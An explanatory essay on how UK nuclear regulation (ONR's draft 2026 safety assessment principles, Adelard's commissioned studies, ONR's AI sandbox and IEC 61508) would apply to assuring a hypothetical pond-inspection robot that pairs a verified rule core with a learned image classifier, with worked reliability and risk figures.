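The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 bars anyone from operating a nuclear installation without a licence, and a condition of the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes the duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, which engineers call ALARP. The law sets goals and lets the operator choose how to meet them. It doesn't prescribe how to weigh a proof against a test record, and it leaves room for AI if the operator maintains the same standards of safety.

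ONR's main guidance is its Safety Assessment Principles, which help inspectors judge safety cases. ONR was revising them in 2026, and the consultation draft is titled *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*. Most of the principles use "should", so an operator can take a different approach but has to show that it achieves equivalent safety.

ONR also pays for research, including two 2026 documents by the consultancy Adelard: a study of AI safety and the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems*. Both contain Adelard's advice to ONR.

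In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and operators work through a proposed use of a new technology together before anyone applies for permission. ONR states that the report on its latest sandbox is not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team would assess any real application.

| Document | Status | Does it cover a proof joined to tests? | Treatment of the least certain component |
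|---|---|---|---|
| Draft principles (ONR) | Guidance for inspectors | By implication, through general principles on evidence | Less certainty about metal parts may be acceptable if other protection exists |
| Study of AI safety (Adelard) | Commissioned research | In part, for two kinds of evidence about one network | The rest of the system has to make up for the AI |
| Route map (Adelard) | Commissioned research | By implication, through levels of autonomy | Risk depends on the consequences of a failure and how easy it is to detect |
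| Sandbox report (ONR) | No formal position | By implication, since neither use includes a verified core | Other steps in the work can reduce reliance on the AI |
| IEC 61508 | International standard | By implication, through rules for combining parts | A weakest-link rule for parts in series |

These documents are easy to overstate. The claim that "ONR has found AI compatible with nuclear regulation" goes further than the sandbox report does, and the claim that "the UK regulator has ruled that AI is unreliable" presents a consultant's opinion as a ruling.

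### The two legs

According to Adelard, the justification of a computer-based safety system in the UK nuclear industry has two parts. The first, production excellence, is a demonstration that the developers did excellent work at every stage, from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose.

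The pond robot's core and classifier would each need both legs. The robot's proof and test record don't correspond to the two legs, because both legs support the same claim about the same system, while the proof concerns the core and the test record concerns the classifier. For the core, developers who prove the rules as they write them would contribute to production excellence. A second team that repeats the proof with a different tool, or runs its own tests on the finished program, would contribute to the independent leg.

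Good practice in conventional software helps developers avoid faults and find those that earlier stages missed. Adelard finds it hard to identify an equivalent for neural networks such as the classifier, since development is often experimental and any written standard may soon be out of date. Even full compliance with a standard might provide little confidence, because nobody can trace a requirement through to the network's behaviour.

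The independent team has a similar problem. It can use static analysis to prove that the program running the network never crashes, for example by dividing by zero, but it can often only test whether the program's answers are right. A safety case could therefore contain a valid proof about the classifier's software that does not support claim 2.

Past practice gives a sense of what failure rates are realistic. The main protection software at Sizewell B had to meet a rate of 1 in 1,000. Under Claim 2, the pond robot's classifier must meet a rate of 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. That is twice as strict, with much weaker evidence about how the component works. A failure in the pond would have far smaller consequences, which is a reason to set a looser target for the classifier but doesn't make the evidence for it any stronger.

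### Grades in series and in parallel

IEC 61508 has rules for combining parts of different quality. It gives each part a systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how well its developers guarded against design faults. If a safety function needs several parts in series, its grade can be no higher than the lowest of theirs. If two sufficiently independent parts have the same grade, and only a fault in both can defeat the safety function, engineers may treat the pair as one grade higher. They may do this only once.

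This is a weakest-link rule, but the standard applies it only to design faults. For random hardware failures in the same safety function, engineers add up the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic and the final device, such as a valve.

If the pond robot's core has grade 3 but nobody can justify a grade for its classifier, a safety function that depends on both has no grade, however good the proof is. The whiskers and their relay form a separate path with its own grade, so the operator can base the safety claim on them instead.

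The minimum grade works well as a veto, because it keeps a well-made core from hiding a poorly supported classifier. As a measure of confidence, it has the usual weakness of a weakest-link rule, since ten grade 2 parts in series still count as grade 2.

IEC 61508 also comes close to refusing the use of AI to correct faults, which it lists as "not recommended" at every SIL above the lowest. That entry is older than today's neural networks and doesn't concern perception, so it doesn't settle whether a classifier may report obstacles.

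### Adelard's verdict

Adelard concludes that an AI component currently can't be as reliable as conventional software, mainly because people can't clearly define what the component should do on every input and testing can cover only part of what it might do. Adelard considers these obstacles effectively insurmountable with current technology in all but the simplest applications.

Adelard counts hand-written expert systems as a kind of AI, but the reasons for its verdict mostly concern learned components. The pond robot's core has a written requirement and a finite set of rules, so neither obstacle applies to it. An operator could justify the core as conventional software and use the special arguments only for the classifier. For the classifier, Adelard's verdict is persuasive at the strict end of ONR's range, near 1 failure in 100,000 demands, but less persuasive for a target such as 1 in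 10, which a few dozen well-chosen encounters can support.

Adelard describes three arguments an operator could still make for using AI at a nuclear site. A real safety case might use a different one for each hazard.

**The system can tolerate the failure.** Here the operator shows that the system stays safe whatever the AI does. For example, an AI might adjust a control setting while conventional hardware keeps the setting below a safe maximum. If there are several settings, the operator has to show that every permitted combination is safe.

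Physical limits can serve the same purpose for a robot. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has about 6 joules of kinetic energy, ignoring the water it drags along. A one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped 60 centimetres lands with about the same energy. If engineers could show that every rack and everything stored in it withstands that impact, the collision claim would not depend on the classifier or the whiskers.

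ALARP also requires the operator to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. Tolerating the failure is not enough because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator working within the same limits would be just as safe.

**Something else prevents the hazard.** This is the argument for the whiskers and other guards. It also applies to human supervisors. Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses is to have a person approve all or key decisions. For more critical uses, the AI might act only when someone asks it to.

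A supervisor has to notice the error in time to act. If a rack becomes visible two metres ahead of the pond robot, which needs one metre of clearance, the operator has about two seconds to press stop. The operator is also looking at the same cloudy image that misled the classifier. Adelard warns that a person in this position may become a "liability sink", responsible for errors that they can't always see or explain.

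A further danger is that people stop checking a machine that usually works. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US discuss this in a 2024 joint paper, in a passage that Adelard reproduces. They suggest that more traditional software or better training could reduce the risk, and that alarms may be needed to show when the AI's performance is questionable. Engineers could verify traditional software used in that role, but the passage is about human trust and doesn't explain how to combine a proof with test results.

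One argument is that the AI reduces risk overall because it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 10 in 10,000 per year when people survey the pond by hand, and an autonomous robot brings the total down to 4 in 10,000. This reduction alone doesn't satisfy ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). If a remotely driven robot would bring the total down to 3 in 10,000 at a similar cost, the operator should use that robot instead.

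Such a comparison needs an estimate of how often the AI fails, which Adelard considers hard to establish. An upper bound may be enough if the robot still reduces risk when its classifier fails as often as the bound allows. ONR adds that the comparison should cover the system's whole life, and that there is often little real-world data to support it.

### Autonomy and detectable failures

Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy, in which an AI provides information, gives advice, takes actions of limited scope, or plans complex sequences of actions by itself. A robot that plans its own route from sensor data is at the highest level. Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where operators can show that all of its possible behaviour is safe. In practice, this mostly means uses with no safety significance, or robots in an enclosed space. Adelard recommends that work on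 assurance start with the three lower levels.

The highest level is difficult because nobody can list everything the AI might decide to do. The pond robot as a whole is autonomous, but its only learned component can misread an image in just two ways, by missing an obstacle or by reporting one that isn't there. Engineers can use the verified rules to work out what the robot may do in each case, so an operator could argue that the AI itself has only limited control. This is probably the best regulatory argument for keeping decisions separate from perception, because it uses the proof to show something that no amount of testing could. The argument would be much weaker if a neural network also chose the route.

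The route map builds on the three regulators' joint paper, which sorts uses of AI by autonomy and by the significance of a failure. Adelard also considers how easily conventional monitors or people can detect a failure, and grades the risk as follows.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

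When the pond robot's classifier misses a rack, it reports nothing, just as it does in open water, so the failure is hard to detect. If the impact on safety is minor, the risk is medium. Whiskers would detect the miss on contact and reduce the risk to low.

Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this grading because it may be hard to determine. Halving the classifier's miss rate therefore wouldn't change the grade, but fitting whiskers would. The grading is reasonable for deciding where to direct scrutiny, but it is too coarse for deciding whether to accept a particular robot, because a classifier that misses 1 rack in 10 gets the same grade as one that misses 1 in 10,000.

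Adelard also thinks that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, and that some safety-critical uses may not be feasible. In its view, the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of the route map.

### What the sandbox tested

ONR's latest sandbox project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved four site operators, the Environment Agency and two other safety regulators. They considered using computer vision to inspect welds and to handle nuclear waste. All the networks learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. The participants discussed mock assurance cases with three main claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to do so.

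In the weld proposal, one network sorts X-ray images into those with defects and those without. Another decides whether each defect is acceptable or needs action. A radiographer then reviews every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the rest. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, demonstrated with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. Finding all of 29 randomly chosen defects would be enough to demonstrate this.

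The 90% target has to apply to the two networks together. The pair misses a serious defect if the first network clears the image or the second classifies the defect as acceptable. If each network caught 90% of serious defects and their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch only 81%. Each would need to catch about 95% for the pair to reach the target.

At 90 per cent, the networks also leave many defects for other protection to catch. If 1 weld in 100 has a defect that needs action, the networks would let through 1 faulty weld in every 1,000. If the radiographer checked a random tenth of the cleared images and never made a mistake, 9 in 10 of the missed defects would still get through. Checking this sample would help estimate the miss rate, but it can't replace another barrier.

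The developers train and test these networks only on images that contain defects. Such tests can measure how many defects the system misses, but not how often it would reject a sound weld. Such false alarms create extra work and reduce the system's benefit.

In one of the waste proposal's two parts, a network analyses video of falling drops of sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the network were right about each drop with 80% probability, it would get at least two out of three right about 90% of the time if its errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if it always got all three right or all three wrong. The network may well make the same error on all three drops, because they come from the same sludge and are filmed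 by the same camera.

In the other part, a network picks out specific items of waste so that the site can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. It currently detects about 80% of these items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of each item it picks out. The system is meant to work faster than the existing manual process while matching its record of sending no items to the wrong place.

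Because the network finds only 80% of the items, the gamma check is crucial, and its position matters. A detector that measures only what the network has picked out can catch a harmless item picked by mistake, but not a radioactive item that the network overlooked. Similarly, the pond robot's core can't stop for a rack that its classifier missed. To catch overlooked radioactive items, the operator would have to measure the rest of the waste too.

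### What the sandbox found

Based on limited information, ONR found no fundamental reason why these approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. It added that each use would still have to meet the safety and environmental requirements. Whether it can depends on the detailed design, the setting and the amount of assurance. The finding doesn't show that 90% or 80% detection would be good enough for any particular safety claim.

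Neither proposal combines a learned component with a verified symbolic core, so the results apply only indirectly to the pond robot. They do suggest that regulators will look at the whole arrangement, including the steps around the AI. In some of the applications, those steps partly limited the consequences of an AI error, so safety depended less on the AI.

ONR is slightly more optimistic than its consultant, Adelard. In a summary of Adelard's 2026 research, ONR accepts that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. But it reports signs that suitable design of the surrounding system may make it possible to show adequate safety in some applications.

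One suggestion from the sandbox is to start with strict controls and relax them as experience accumulates. The pond robot might begin at half speed under constant supervision. Since the proof is complete before the first dive, any later relaxation would have to be justified by the operating record. But encounters at half speed don't show that the classifier can make "obstacle ahead" true as early as a higher speed requires.

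ONR also says that not every change to a system requires complete revalidation, and suggests assessing the impact of each change. This is compatible with Adelard's view that retraining a network probably does require complete revalidation. New propellers on the pond robot, by contrast, would mainly require new stopping trials.

### The revised principles

ONR consulted on the new edition of its principles from 27 July to 18 September 2026. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026) and promised to respond to the comments (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). At the start of December, the final version had not yet appeared.

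The draft includes guidance on using AI to write a safety case. The owner of the case has to check that anything AI generates is fit for purpose, and should tell readers if AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR used AI, with human oversight, to improve the drafting of the principles (ONR, 2026). This guidance would matter if a language model wrote part of the pond robot's safety case, but it doesn't help an inspector decide whether the classifier is good enough.

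An inspector can turn to the general principles for that. In an earlier study for ONR, in 2021, Adelard found the previous edition of the principles strong but thought the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. The same may be true of the new edition, whose principles on risk and protection apply equally to robots and pumps.

The draft gives inspectors numerical levels for judging risk. For a single type of accident that gives someone on the site a dose of 2 to 20 millisieverts, ONR regards a frequency above 1 in 10 per year as unacceptable. Below 1 in 1,000 per year, inspectors should not press for further improvements. These levels have no legal status, and the ALARP duty still applies.

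Suppose the pond robot meets 1,000 obstacles a year and every collision causes a dose in that range. If it fails on 1 demand in 1,000, as the top claim permits, it will collide about once a year, ten times the level that ONR considers unacceptable. A guard that cut the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, including overruns, would reduce this to one collision in 100 years, which lies between the two levels. Reaching the lower level would require a failure rate of 1 in a million.

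Anderson and Dennis estimated a dose below 2 millisieverts, which is under the lowest band in ONR's table for people on the site. The operator's evidence about the consequences of a collision may therefore matter more to the decision than evidence about the classifier. ONR notes that inspectors may concentrate on the hazard, meaning the possible harm, when knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

ONR wants best estimates for these comparisons where practicable. The worst-case figure from Bishop and colleagues' formula, about 1 in 16 for the pond robot, is much more cautious than a best estimate. Using such figures in the comparisons would make nearly every learned component look unacceptable. But a best estimate alone would not show how little anyone knows about the component. Under the draft, operators are asked to address this separately by identifying uncertainties and offsetting them with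 appropriate conservatism in the case itself. For the classifier, an operator might report a best estimate of the miss rate, state the assessor's doubt beside it, and choose a lower speed or longer whiskers because of that doubt.

ONR's principles for metal components offer a useful comparison. Reactor vessels and similar parts fail suddenly so rarely that engineers often can't calculate a plausible failure frequency and rely mainly on established engineering practice. Where the case depends on a part not failing at all, ONR expects the part to be as free of defects as possible and to tolerate any it has. ONR may accept less certainty about the metal if effective protection exists.

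A learned component would do badly under the stricter approach, because nobody can inspect a network for defects the way an engineer inspects a weld, and a small change in an image can change the network's answer. The component would have a better chance under the more lenient approach, if the protection around it is effective. The draft doesn't apply these principles for metal to AI, but they show that ONR already accepts weaker evidence about a component when something else can prevent its failure from causing an accident.
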